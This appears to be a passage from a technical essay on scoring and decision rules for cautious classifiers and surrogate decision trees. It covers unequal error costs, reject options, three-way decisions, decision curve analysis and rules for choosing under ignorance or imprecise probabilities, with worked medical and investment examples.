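| λ = 1.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| θ = 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| γ = 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| λ = 3.11 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The λ formula gives the most credit to answers that name many classes. If a user accepts a credit of 0.80 for an answer that names two classes, the λ formula gives nearly half credit to one that names all ten and so rules nothing out, while the θ formula gives it about a fifth. A user who chose λ by thinking about pairs may not have intended to give that much credit to a ten-class answer.

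Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, list properties that reveal the problem. One, unimodality, requires an answer's expected score to rise to a single peak and then fall as the answer includes more classes. They prove that the θ formula has this property for θ between 1 and 3. At 3, a pair containing the correct class earns as much as the correct class alone, and above 3 it earns more.

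Under the λ formula, the best label can jump from one class to all of them. Suppose one of ten classes has a probability of 46% and each of the others has 6%. At λ = 3.11, naming only the leading class has an expected score of 0.46. Adding a second class lowers the score to 0.42 and adding a third lowers it to 0.41, but naming all ten raises it to 0.48. The best label is therefore all ten, even though the leading class is almost eight times as likely as any other. Under the θ formula with θ = 2.2, the best label is the leading class alone. For explanations with more than two or three classes, the θ formula looks like the safer choice.

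Tran and colleagues also introduce a property called nested coarsening, which requires that when a user raises the credit for imprecise answers, the best answer may gain classes but never lose one. The λ formula has this property for a single case with known probabilities, because a higher λ always favours the wider of two answers. IEMM trees can still violate it, as when raising λ from 0 to 1 changed a point's label from "group 1" to "group 2". This happens because of how the tree places its boundaries, so a different utility function wouldn't fix it.

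*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* also proposes letting users set the credit, but some choices would remain. Lopes de Souza and colleagues question whether a wrong answer should always earn nothing. If the true class is C, a user may prefer the wrong answer "A or B" to the wrong answer "A", because its imprecision is at least a warning that the classifier is unreliable. They also doubt that the number of classes in an answer always determines how useful it is. If a picture shows a car, an answer that lists three kinds of vehicle, including a car, may be more useful than "car or animal", although it names more classes. All three formulas, with rewards of 1 and 0, would give "car or animal" the higher score.

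## Whether some classes should cost more to get wrong than others

Missing a cancer is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, but the caution weight λ doesn't account for this. It balances too much doubt against too little and treats the classes alike, so swapping the names "negative" and "positive" throughout the data would leave every tree's score unchanged. A user who wants a tree to err towards "positive" has to give missed positives a higher cost than false alarms.

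### Chow's rule with unequal costs

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and declining costs c. With two classes, the classifier should decline when the probability of disease is between c and 1 − c (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). This range is always centred on 50% because both kinds of error cost the same.

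Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the rule to unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, and let a missed case cost m, a false alarm f and doubt d. The expected costs are then:

- "negative": p × m
- "positive": (1 − p) × f
- doubt: d

"Negative" has a lower expected loss than doubt when p is below d/m, and "positive" has a lower expected loss than doubt when p is above 1 − d/f. Between these limits, doubt has the lowest expected loss. With m = 20, f = 2 and d = 1, the limits are 0.05 and 0.5, so a patient with a 6% chance of disease gets a doubt label and one with a 51% chance gets "positive".

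| Missed case (m) | False alarm (f) | Doubt (d) | "Negative" below | "Positive" above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The cost of a missed case affects only the lower limit. Doubling it moves some patients from "negative" to "uncertain" but moves no one to "positive". To get more "positive" labels, the cost of a false alarm has to fall or the cost of answering "uncertain" has to rise. Multiplying all three costs by the same number changes neither limit.

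In the last row, the cost of doubt is too high for it to be used. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. With m = 20 and f = 2, the expected cost of the better definite answer is highest at p = 1/11, where both answers cost 1.82. Doubt therefore has to cost less than 1.82, or in general less than mf/(m + f). This limit is always below f, so a doctor for whom doubt costs as much as a false alarm can simply answer "positive", however bad a missed case would be.

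Friedel (2005), in *On Abstaining Classifiers*, reached the same limit by counting cases. Suppose a share s of the patients labelled "doubt" have the disease. Doubt costs less than labelling them all "negative" only if d < s × m, and less than labelling them all "positive" only if d < (1 − s) × f. So d/m must be below s and d/f below 1 − s, which means d/m + d/f must be below 1, as before. The argument doesn't require accurate probabilities for individual patients, so it also works for the leaves of a tree.

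Friedel assumes that doubt costs the same for both classes, since nobody knows yet which class the patient belongs to. But if doubt means a three-week wait for a scan, the wait harms a patient with cancer more than a healthy one. Pietraszek (2004), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, therefore allows two costs for doubt. If doubt costs 4 for a sick patient and 1 for a healthy one, while m and f stay at 20 and 2, the doubt region shrinks to disease probabilities between 0.06 and 0.20. A patient with a 30% chance of disease then gets the label "positive", because waiting has a higher expected cost.

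### Three-way decisions and the leaves of a tree

Rough set theory also leads to the same limits. It studies groups of cases with identical recorded measurements. If only some members of a group have the disease, one can accept the whole group as diseased, reject it or defer the decision. In Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions, expected cost determines the choice. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the theory's two thresholds as tolerance levels for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives Yao's formulas for these thresholds, which reduce to d/m and 1 − d/f if correct answers cost nothing and doubt costs the same for both classes.

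A leaf is such a group, because a reader who has only the tree can't tell the leaf's patients apart. For a surrogate tree, p becomes the share of the leaf's patients whom the classifier labels "positive". The table shows five leaves of 100 patients each under two sets of costs.

| Share the classifier labels "positive" | Equal errors, doubt at a fifth of an error | m = 20, f = 2, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
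| 2% | negative | negative |
| 8% | negative | doubt |
| 30% | doubt | doubt |
| 60% | doubt | positive |
| 96% | positive | positive |

Both columns have 200 patients labelled "doubt", but the unequal costs move those labels towards the low-risk leaves. With costs of 20, 2 and 1, the total cost is 408 for the labels in the middle column and 328 for those in the last.

A lower limit of 5% requires large leaves. In the six-patient leaf from the kidney-stone study, a single patient shifts the share labelled "positive" by 17 percentage points. Even if the classifier labels nobody in a leaf "positive", the leaf needs 59 randomly drawn patients for 95% confidence that the true share is below 5%.

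The analyst can also change the costs unintentionally through the choice of patients. Friedel proves that changing the mix of classes in the data has the same effect as changing the costs. Suppose 5% of patients have the disease, and an analyst fits the tree to a sample in which half do. Each missed case then counts ten times as much as it should and each false alarm about half as much, so the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm is 19 times what the analyst intended.

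Derner applied three-way decisions to robots that take instructions in plain language. A language model estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot then carries it out, asks a question or refuses. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, and carrying out an impossible one costs 3. If the only alternative to "clear" is "unsafe", the robot acts only when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the only alternative is "impossible", 67% is enough. In tests on household instructions, this rule had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included putting the costs in the model's prompt. Across all the tests, it allowed none of the 142 unsafe instructions.

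The rule did badly when the probabilities were coarse. In one version, the only evidence was a vote among ten answers from the same model. Every instruction on which all ten agreed got the same probability of being clear. For two of the six model set-ups, that probability was too low for the robot ever to carry out a clear instruction. A tree with a few small leaves could fail in the same way and never label anyone "negative".

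### What the utility function over labels can't express

Under the definition that Lopes de Souza and colleagues use, every contradiction scores 0, so saying "negative" when the classifier says "positive" is as bad as the reverse. If the classifier always names a single class and labels a share p of a leaf's patients "positive", then the leaf label "positive" scores p and "negative" scores 1 − p. The two tie at p = 0.5, so "positive" can never be the best label for a leaf where the classifier gives it to fewer than half the patients. Any doubt region must also include 0.5, so no numbers the user chooses can produce the region from 0.075 to 0.25 in the earlier table.

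The definition lets the credit for doubt vary by class, although the λ formula doesn't, because it depends only on the number of classes. But varying this credit is a poor substitute for weighting mistakes by class. Suppose doubt earns 0.5 whichever class is correct, so that it never beats both definite labels. To protect sick patients, a user raises the credit for doubt to 0.95 when the correct class is "positive". Doubt is then the best label for leaves where between 34% and 91% of cases are positive. Most of that range is above 50%, so the change mainly replaces "positive" labels with doubt, which isn't what the user wanted.

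Class costs work better where the classifier is uncertain. If it labels 45% of the cases in a leaf "negative", 40% "positive" and 15% "negative or positive", a user can count the "negative or positive" cases fully towards "positive" and not at all towards "negative". "Positive" then scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.45. This only makes a difference in leaves where the classifier often gives an uncertain label.

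Lopes de Souza and colleagues leave utility functions that score some contradictions above 0 to future work. The costs of 20, 2 and 1 are enough to build one for two classes:

| Tree's label | Classifier: negative | Classifier: positive | Classifier: doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| positive | 0.90 | 1 | 0.97 |
| doubt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

Each entry is 1 minus a twentieth of the extra cost of the tree's label compared with an exact match. The last column assumes that 20% of the patients the classifier is in doubt about have the disease. For these patients, "negative" costs 4 on average, "positive" 1.6 and doubt 1. When the classifier always names a single class, this table gives the correct doubt region, from 0.05 to 0.5.

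The new table can also change where a tree splits. Suppose a region has 100 patients, the classifier labels 80 of them "negative" and 20 "positive", and the tree can split them once, by blood pressure. The tree labels everyone above the cutoff "positive" and everyone else "negative".

| | Cut at 160 | Cut at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's positives that the tree misses | 8 | 1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 11 |
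| Score under the original definition | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| Score under the new table | 0.918 | 0.979 |

Neither tree uses a doubt label, so under the original definition the cut at 160 scores higher at every λ. Under the new table, the cut at 140 scores higher by a wide margin. It still does if the analyst relabels the patients below 160 as doubtful, which raises the 160 tree's score to 0.955. These scores all look high because a missed case is so much worse than anything else in the table, and even a tree that gives everyone a doubt label would score 0.95.

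An analyst can't simply put this table into IEMM. When λ is 0 or above, IEMM adds up the utilities of the labels a split rules out. Suppose the first split leaves the centre for "negative" alone on one side, and the classifier labels a patient "negative". Keeping the patient on that side rules out "positive" and doubt, which are worth 0.90 and 0.95, or 1.85 together. Sending the patient to the other side rules out only "negative", which is worth 1. IEMM would therefore favour sending healthy patients away from the correct label. Average loss, which IEMM uses for negative λ, avoids the problem here because it is 0 on the "negative" side and 0.075 on the other.

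### Counting the same cost twice

Class costs make more sense for a classifier than for a description of one. Suppose the developer has already used the costs of 20 and 2 to set the classifier's threshold, so it labels patients "positive" when their risk is above 9%. In one leaf, 10% of patients get that label. Their average risk is 15%, and the average risk of the others is 3%, so the leaf's overall risk is 4.2%. This is below the 5% limit, so the label with the lowest expected cost is "negative". But if the analyst treats the classifier's labels as the truth and applies the same costs again, the 10% share of positive labels leads to a doubt label.

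Without the option of doubt, costs of 20 and 2 label a leaf "positive" whenever the classifier gives that label to more than 9% of the patients in it. The tree could then misstate the classifier's output for nine in ten patients in that leaf. This may be acceptable to a doctor who will act on the tree alone, but it makes the tree useless to an auditor who wants to find out what the classifier does. The case for unequal costs is strongest when the reader will act on the tree and the classifier was built without unequal costs.

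### Inferring the costs from treatment decisions

Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, argue that costs depend on how people will use a model, not on the model itself. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating these costs a main difficulty in applying the cost-based version of rough set theory. Friedel's medical example involves harms with no common unit: a false alarm costs money and causes stress, a missed case can have much more severe consequences, and doubt leads to further tests.

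Doctors reveal a ratio of costs when they say how likely a disease must be before they would treat it. If a doctor would treat at 10% but not below, then at 10% the two expected costs are equal, so 0.1 × m = 0.9 × f, and a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses this threshold t to calculate a model's net benefit:

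net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One tree finds 80 of them and raises 150 false alarms, while another finds 90 and raises 300. At a threshold of 10%, their net benefits are 0.063 and 0.057, so the first tree is better. At 5%, they are 0.072 and 0.074, so the second is better. An analyst can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds to compare the trees with each other and with treating everyone or nobody. The two trees tie at 6.25%, and the first is better above that, so doctors with thresholds of 8% and 20% can choose the same tree without agreeing on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

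Two more questions extend the method to doubt: below what probability of disease would a doctor send a patient home without a test, and above what probability would the doctor treat without one? If the answers are 5% and 50%, and doubt costs 1, then a miss costs m = 1/0.05 = 20 and a false alarm costs f = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The original question then serves as a check, because these costs imply that the doctor should treat above 9% when no test is available.

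If the doctor says 18% instead, the answers may still be consistent, because they fit a cost of 23 for a missed case and 5 for a false alarm if doubt costs 4 for a sick patient and 1 for a healthy one. Hu shows more generally that different sets of costs can produce the same abstaining classifier, so two limits on the doubt region aren't enough to recover all the costs. Unequal limits don't prove that the costs are unequal, either. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off between errors and abstentions than Chow's rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

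The cost of leaving a case undecided is often the hardest to state, and Pietraszek found that it strongly affects how often a classifier abstains. He proposes instead limiting abstentions to the number of cases that can be handled. If 100 patients arrive each day and specialists can review 20, the classifier may abstain on at most 20%, and within that limit it minimises the cost of errors per patient classified. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses no costs, only a separate limit on the share of each class left undecided.

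Hu also suggests a way to choose a classifier without stating costs, by picking the one whose answers carry the most information about the true class. This protects rare classes, which a classifier that only minimises its error rate may ignore. However, the measure depends only on how often each answer occurs with each class. A rare, harmless rash would get as much protection as an equally rare cancer, so the measure can't replace a judgement about harm.

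### Whose costs the tree should use

A doctor's treatment threshold may include the fear of a lawsuit, a cost to the doctor and not the patient. Other people affected by the decision have their own costs. In the example below, the patient dreads a missed cancer and doesn't mind another test, the hospital has a long waiting list for tests, and the regulator worries about needless surgery. The last column gives the labels each would want for the five leaves with shares of 2%, 8%, 30%, 60% and 96%.

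| | m | f | d | Doubt region | Labels for the five leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 40 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.88 | doubt, doubt, doubt, doubt, positive |
| Hospital | 20 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.08 to 0.25 | negative, doubt, positive, positive, positive |
| Regulator | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.90 | negative, doubt, doubt, doubt, positive |

They agree on only two leaves. Averaging their costs would hide the disagreement, and in this case it would give exactly the labels the regulator wants. Derner describes the robot's costs as the operator's preference, not an estimate, and tests ten other sets of costs to see how much they matter. A hospital could do the same with a tree by printing the share beside each leaf's label and marking the leaves whose label changes between the patient's costs and its own. This works for labels, but the costs also affect where the tree splits. If the patient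 would have split at 140 and the hospital at 160, relabelling the leaves can't give both of them the tree they want.

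## Which attitude to risk and ignorance the weight expresses

People who agree on every cost can still choose differently when they don't know the probabilities. For the earlier patient, with masses of 0.55 on A, 0.25 on B and 0.20 on "A or B", the chance of A could be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the probabilities aren't known exactly. The caution weight λ resembles one of these rules when it is positive and another when it is negative.

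### Choosing without any probabilities

Denœux compares the rules using the example of an investor who must pick one of five stocks. The payoff depends on which of three economic scenarios occurs, and the investor has no idea how likely each one is. Stock 5 pays 35, 20 and 23 in the three scenarios. Stock 1 always pays at least as much and sometimes more, so it dominates stock 5, and the investor can rule stock 5 out. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this step, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining options.

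| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 28.3 | 71 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 33.7 | 45 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41.0 | 27 |

- **Maximin** looks only at the worst payoff and selects stock 1, which never pays less than 23.
- **Maximax** looks only at the best payoff and selects stock 3.
- **The Hurwicz rule** gives the worst payoff a weight of α, the pessimism index, and the best payoff a weight of 1 − α. At α = 0.5 it selects stock 4.
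- **The Laplace rule** treats the scenarios as equally likely, so it selects the highest average, again stock 4.
- **Minimax regret** selects stock 2. Regret is the difference between a stock's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario, and the rule makes the greatest regret as small as possible.
- **Ordered weighted averages** sort each stock's payoffs from best to worst and apply a fixed weight to each place in the order. All the rules above except minimax regret are special cases.

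Each of the four stocks is therefore the best choice under some rule. Under the Hurwicz rule, stock 3 is best up to a pessimism index of 0.49, stock 4 from there to 0.975, and stock 1 above that. Stock 2 is never best under this rule, because its worst and best payoffs are both lower than those of stock 4. An ordered weighted average can rank stock 2 above stock 4 because it also includes the middle payoff, which is 49 for stock 2 and 25 for stock 4. With weights of 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15, stock 2 comes out slightly ahead.

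### What the Arrow and Hurwicz axioms rule out

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four conditions that any rule for choosing under ignorance should meet:

1. If some of the best options on a long list are also on a shorter list taken from it, they are exactly the best options on the shorter list.
2. Renaming the options or the scenarios changes nothing.
3. If two scenarios have the same payoffs for every option, deleting one of them changes nothing.
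4. An option that dominates a best option is also a best option, and an option dominated by a rejected one is also rejected.

Minimax regret breaks the first condition. Suppose a sixth stock pays 0, 100 and 0. Its greatest regret is 49, so the investor won't buy it, but it raises the best payoff in scenario 2 from 96 to 100. The greatest regret of stock 2 rises from 26 to 30, while that of stock 4 stays at 27. Adding a stock the investor won't buy therefore makes them prefer stock 4 to stock 2.

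The Laplace rule violates the third. Denœux splits scenario 1 into "scenario 1, and there is life on Mars" and "scenario 1, and there is no life on Mars". The payoffs are the same in both, but scenario 1 now counts twice in the average, so stock 2 overtakes stock 4 by 42.5 to 36.25. If the investor then learns that there is no life on Mars, the rule favors stock 4 again.

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, given some regularity assumptions, a rule that meets all four conditions can depend only on the worst and best payoffs of each option. This is a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule, but an awkward consequence is that the rule ignores how many scenarios give each payoff. Suppose one stock pays 100 in nine scenarios out of ten and nothing in the tenth, and another pays 100 only in the tenth. The Hurwicz rule rates them equally at every level of pessimism. A defender can reply that if the investor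 knows nothing, the number of scenarios reflects only how someone chose to describe the world. Few investors know that little, so the axioms are most convincing for the part of the evidence that is missing.

### From ignorance to partial evidence

A mass function separates ignorance from risk. Denœux shows that most decision rules for mass functions first apply a rule for ignorance within each set of classes, then average the results using the masses as probabilities. Using maximin in the first step gives the lower expected utility, and using maximax gives the upper expected utility. If all the mass is on single classes, these rules all reduce to ordinary expected utility.

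In the investment example, suppose the evidence puts a mass of 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on "1 or 2", 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on the set of all three. The expected payoff of stock 2 then lies between 30.2 and 54.8. Both bounds are higher than any other stock's, so stock 2 is best at every level of pessimism. It is also the best choice under the extended versions of the Laplace and minimax regret rules. The rules therefore no longer disagree, even though half the mass is still on sets of several scenarios.

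For the patient with masses of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, suppose a correct label is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the doubt label "A or B" 0.65 whichever class is correct. The expected utility of "A" is between 0.55 and 0.75, so the Hurwicz rule with pessimism index α gives it a value of 0.75 − 0.20α. This is less than 0.65 when α is above 0.5, which makes "A or B" the better choice. The pessimism index affects the choice only because 0.65 lies between 0.55 and 0.75. If "A or B" were worth 0.80, it would be the better choice for every α, and if it were worth 0.50, "A" would be.

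With two classes, the Laplace rule is the same as the Hurwicz rule at α = 0.5, because there are no payoffs between the worst and the best. Minimax regret gives the same result as maximin here. *Partial Classification in the Belief Function Framework* (Ma and Denœux, 2021) proves that minimax regret and maximin always agree when all correct single-class answers are worth the same.

Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, doubted that people have ready-made utilities to measure, so he proposed a method that starts from goals instead. In a two-class problem, the goals could be "name a set that contains the true class" and "name the true class alone". A label's score for each goal is the goal's importance times the sum of the belief and the plausibility that the label meets it. For this patient, the doubt label wins if the first goal has more than 65% of the total importance,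 exactly as for a Hurwicz chooser with a pessimism index of 0.5.

### Rules that leave options unranked

All these rules rank every pair of options. Other rules rank a pair only when the evidence is strong enough, and then return every option that no other option ranks above. They compare "A" with "B" and give a doubt label when neither ranks above the other, so nobody has to set a value for doubt.

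- **Interval dominance** ranks one option above another if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's highest.
- **Maximality** ranks one option above another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability distribution that fits the evidence.
- **E-admissibility** keeps every option that is best under at least one of those distributions.

For the patient above, "A" is worth at least 0.55 and "B" at most 0.45, so interval dominance returns "A" alone, as do the other two. A doctor who values doubt at 0.80 would give the same patient a doubt label. A theory designed for caution can therefore return a definite answer when ordinary expected utility, with a high value placed on doubt, does not.

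With two classes and equal costs, interval dominance returns a single class whenever that class has more than half the mass. A patient with a mass of 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B gets the label "A", although B is almost as likely. The rule learner of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez uses the same test, so it has the same weakness.

The investment example shows how the three rules differ. Interval dominance keeps all four stocks because their ranges of expected payoff overlap. But stock 2's lowest expected payoff and stock 4's highest come from different probabilities. Under every distribution that fits the evidence, stock 2's expected payoff is at least 0.4 higher than stock 4's, so maximality drops stock 4, and it drops stock 3 for the same reason. Maximality keeps stock 1, which has the highest expected payoff when the probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4 (31.4 against 30.2 for stock 2). Stock 1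 is therefore also E-admissible. Maximality and E-admissibility are better rules than interval dominance but take more computation, and E-admissibility requires solving an optimisation problem for each option.

Ma and Denœux's 2019 experiment was on the credit for naming several classes, which increases with the tolerance γ. In the same experiment, they also tested rules that leave options unranked.

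| Tolerance γ | Single-class answers, six rules that put a value on doubt | Single-class answers, interval dominance or maximality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 80% to 81% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 57% to 58% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 97% |

The six rules in the middle column differ by less than one percentage point at each tolerance, even though they include both maximin and maximax. The credit for doubt had a large effect, but the attitude to ignorance had almost none, probably because the classifier put little mass on ignorance. The rules diverged on artificial data when the researchers added heavy noise to the test cases. Maximax still named a single class most of the time and scored worse than most of the others, while maximin was the most cautious and made fewer errors. A hospital therefore has more reason to consider a pessimistic rule if its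 patients will differ from those in the training data.

A set of unranked options still leaves the doctor to choose. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), a health economics paper, notes that maximality and E-admissibility give a single value only with a further convention for selecting or reporting an option. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) concludes that the choice of rule depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for ambiguity. Maximality and E-admissibility can assign the label "uncertain" without setting a value for doubt, but whoever acts on that label must still decide what it is worth.

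### Where λ fits among the rules

Lopes de Souza and colleagues describe caution as awareness of a model's limits and the resulting risk aversion. Neither they nor Denœux compare λ with the rules above, but the formulas are simple enough to compare. IEMM's expected utility treats the classifier's label as the truth, so a tree that reproduces the classifier's doubt gets the maximum score. The standard rules score a prediction only against the true class, so "A or B" earns the same credit, here called c, wherever the mass lies.

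| Tree's label | Where the mass lies | Hurwicz rule | λ above 0 | λ below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | "A or B" | 1 − α | 0 | 2^(−1/\|λ\|) |
| A or B | A or B alone | c | 2^(−1/λ) | 0 |
| A or B | "A or B" | c | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows how the rules treat the unassigned mass. When λ is positive, "A" gets no credit from this mass, as under maximin, whether λ is 0.1 or 100. Raising λ increases only the credit for an unnecessary "uncertain". When λ is negative, an unnecessary "uncertain" gets no credit, and λ sets a pessimism index of 1 − 2^(−1/|λ|), which is 0.75 at λ = −0.5, 0.5 at λ = −1, 0.29 at λ = −2 and 0 at minus infinity. A user who moves λ from −2 to 2 therefore changes how optimistically the rule treats missing evidence while λ is below zero, and how much credit it gives an unnecessary "uncertain" once λ is above zero.

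The last row makes IEMM's score favour doubt more than maximin does. Suppose a region has masses of 0.70 on A, 0.10 on B and 0.20 on "A or B", and needless doubt scores 0.65. Under maximin, "A" scores 0.70 and doubt scores 0.65, so "A" wins. IEMM's score gives doubt full credit on the 0.20 and 0.65 credit on the other 0.80, a total of 0.72, so doubt wins. The extra credit makes sense if the tree is meant to describe the classifier, but a doctor treating a patient gains nothing extra from knowing that the classifier was uncertain too.

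At λ = −1, single-class labels score exactly as they do under the extended Laplace rule, which divides the mass on a set equally among its classes, so the Mars objection applies. Suppose a region has masses of 0.40 on a blood clot, 0.25 on pneumonia and 0.35 on "pneumonia or bronchitis". Pneumonia scores 0.25 + 0.35/2 = 0.425 and is the best label. If the developer then splits bronchitis into acute and chronic classes, the 0.35 is divided by three. Pneumonia falls to 0.367 and "clot" becomes the best label, although the evidence about the patients hasn't changed. Under the Hurwicz rule with a pessimism index of 0.5, pneumonia would score 0.425 before and after the split.

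### Risk, ignorance and unequal stakes

A doctor may prefer the label "uncertain" for at least three reasons. The first is aversion to risk, where the doctor knows the probabilities but prefers a modest sure result to a gamble. Zaffalon and colleagues used this reason to justify giving more than half credit to a pair of labels that includes the true one. The second is aversion to ignorance, where the doctor fears the worst about whatever the evidence leaves open. The third is unequal stakes, as when missing a disease is far worse than a false alarm.

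These motives can produce the same label for one patient and different labels for another. The table shows four doctors. The first three assign equal costs to both kinds of error. The first values doubt at 0.70 and has a pessimism index of 0.5; the corresponding figures are 0.60 and 1 for the second, and 0.70 and 0 for the third. The fourth has a pessimism index of 0.5 and assigns costs of 20 to a missed case, 2 to a false alarm and 1 to doubt.

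| Mass on low, high, "low or high" | Averse to risk | Averse to ignorance | Averse to risk, hopeful about ignorance | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.35, 0 | doubt | low | doubt | doubt |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | doubt | doubt | low | doubt |
| 0.35, 0.65, 0 | doubt | high | doubt | high |

A λ of 1.9 reproduces the first doctor's labels, and a λ of 1.4 reproduces the second's. No λ reproduces the labels of the other two doctors. The third doctor accepts gaps in the evidence but not mixed evidence, perhaps because gaps in this clinic usually come from late laboratory results that turn out normal. A positive λ high enough to give the first patient a doubt label also gives one to the second, and a negative λ never gives one to the first. The fourth doctor treats the first and last patients differently, although they are mirror images, which no λ can distinguish.

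Ma and Denœux represent the three motives separately. A table of utilities for single-class answers represents the stakes, γ sets the credit for imprecise answers, and α sets the degree of pessimism. In one of their examples, a wrong answer has a utility of 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the class, γ is 0.7, and the masses are 0.7 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.2 on "A or B". The expected utility of answering "A" is then between 0.76 and 0.92, and that of expressing doubt by answering "A or B" is about 0.78. Maximin and minimax regret choose doubt, while maximax, the Laplace extension and the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.7 choose "A". The Hurwicz rule chooses doubt only if α exceeds about 0.86, so a fairly pessimistic doctor would still answer "A".

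The drawback is that the user must set more numbers. The procedure for learning a user's preferences in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* wouldn't supply all of them, because it assumes that the user ranks classifiers by expected utility. It can reveal how much credit the user gives an imprecise answer, but not how the user feels about missing evidence. Jean-Yves Jaffray's work on belief functions suggests a question that would reveal this. Suppose a label is either right or wrong, with no further information about which. What known chance of being wrong would make another label equally attractive? A doctor who answers 50% has a pessimism index of 0.5, and one who answers 80% has an index of 0.8.

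### Whether caution belongs in the utilities

A Bayesian would say that only two of the three motives are legitimate. Leonard Savage argued from requirements of rationality that people should always maximise expected utility using some subjective probability. On this view, risk aversion and unequal stakes can go into the utilities, but someone who lacks evidence should make the best estimate they can rather than assume the worst. For the patient with 0.20 on "A or B", the Bayesian divides that mass between A and B and uses the same division to judge every label. The maximin chooser counts all of it as B when judging "A" and all of it as A when judging "B".

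This inconsistency can cost money. A maximin chooser values a bet that pays 1 if the patient is A at 0.55, and a similar bet on B at 0.25. If someone can make the chooser trade at those prices, the chooser sells both bets for 0.80 and then has to pay out 1 whatever happens, a guaranteed loss called a Dutch book. Philippe Smets used this argument to defend a compromise, which is to represent beliefs with masses but divide each mass equally among its classes before making a decision. This is the extended Laplace rule, so the results depend on how finely the classes are divided.

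Supporters of imprecise probability answer that nobody has to trade at a single price. In Peter Walley's theory, 0.55 is the most the person will pay for the bet on A, and 0.75 is the least they will sell it for. Between those prices they decline to trade, so they never sell the pair for 0.80. But a doctor can't always decline, because doing nothing is also a treatment decision.

People's choices depart from Savage's theory. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies that it is less likely, so no probabilities fit both. The Hurwicz rule fits both whenever the pessimism index is above 0.5. The rule therefore describes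 a common attitude, though a Bayesian can regard that attitude as a mistake.

A stronger argument for imprecise probability is that it helps a doctor decide what to do about the doubt. Willot, Destercke and Belahcene (2023), in *Les implicants premiers, un outil polyvalent pour l'explication de classification robuste*, study classifiers that use a set of probability distributions and return two classes when neither is more probable under every distribution. They distinguish doubt caused by ambiguity, which a slight change in the model's information would resolve, from doubt caused by lack of knowledge, which would take much more information to resolve. In the first case, more training data probably won't help, and it is better to find out which features make the patient ambiguous. In the second, it is more useful to work out which data to collect.

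Like Fernandes and Rocha, Willot and colleagues look for the smallest set of measurements that guarantees an uncertain answer. If a patient's first three results form such a set, the model can't give a definite answer whatever further measurements show. If the set is empty, the model's information is too imprecise to separate the two classes for any patient.

A Bayesian can reach similar advice by calculating how much a further test is likely to change the decision. That effect may be large for the patient with 0.20 on "A or B" and small for one whose evidence is complete but mixed, even if both have a 65% chance of being A. But besides the 65%, the calculation requires a probability for each possible test result, which is often what the missing evidence would have supplied.

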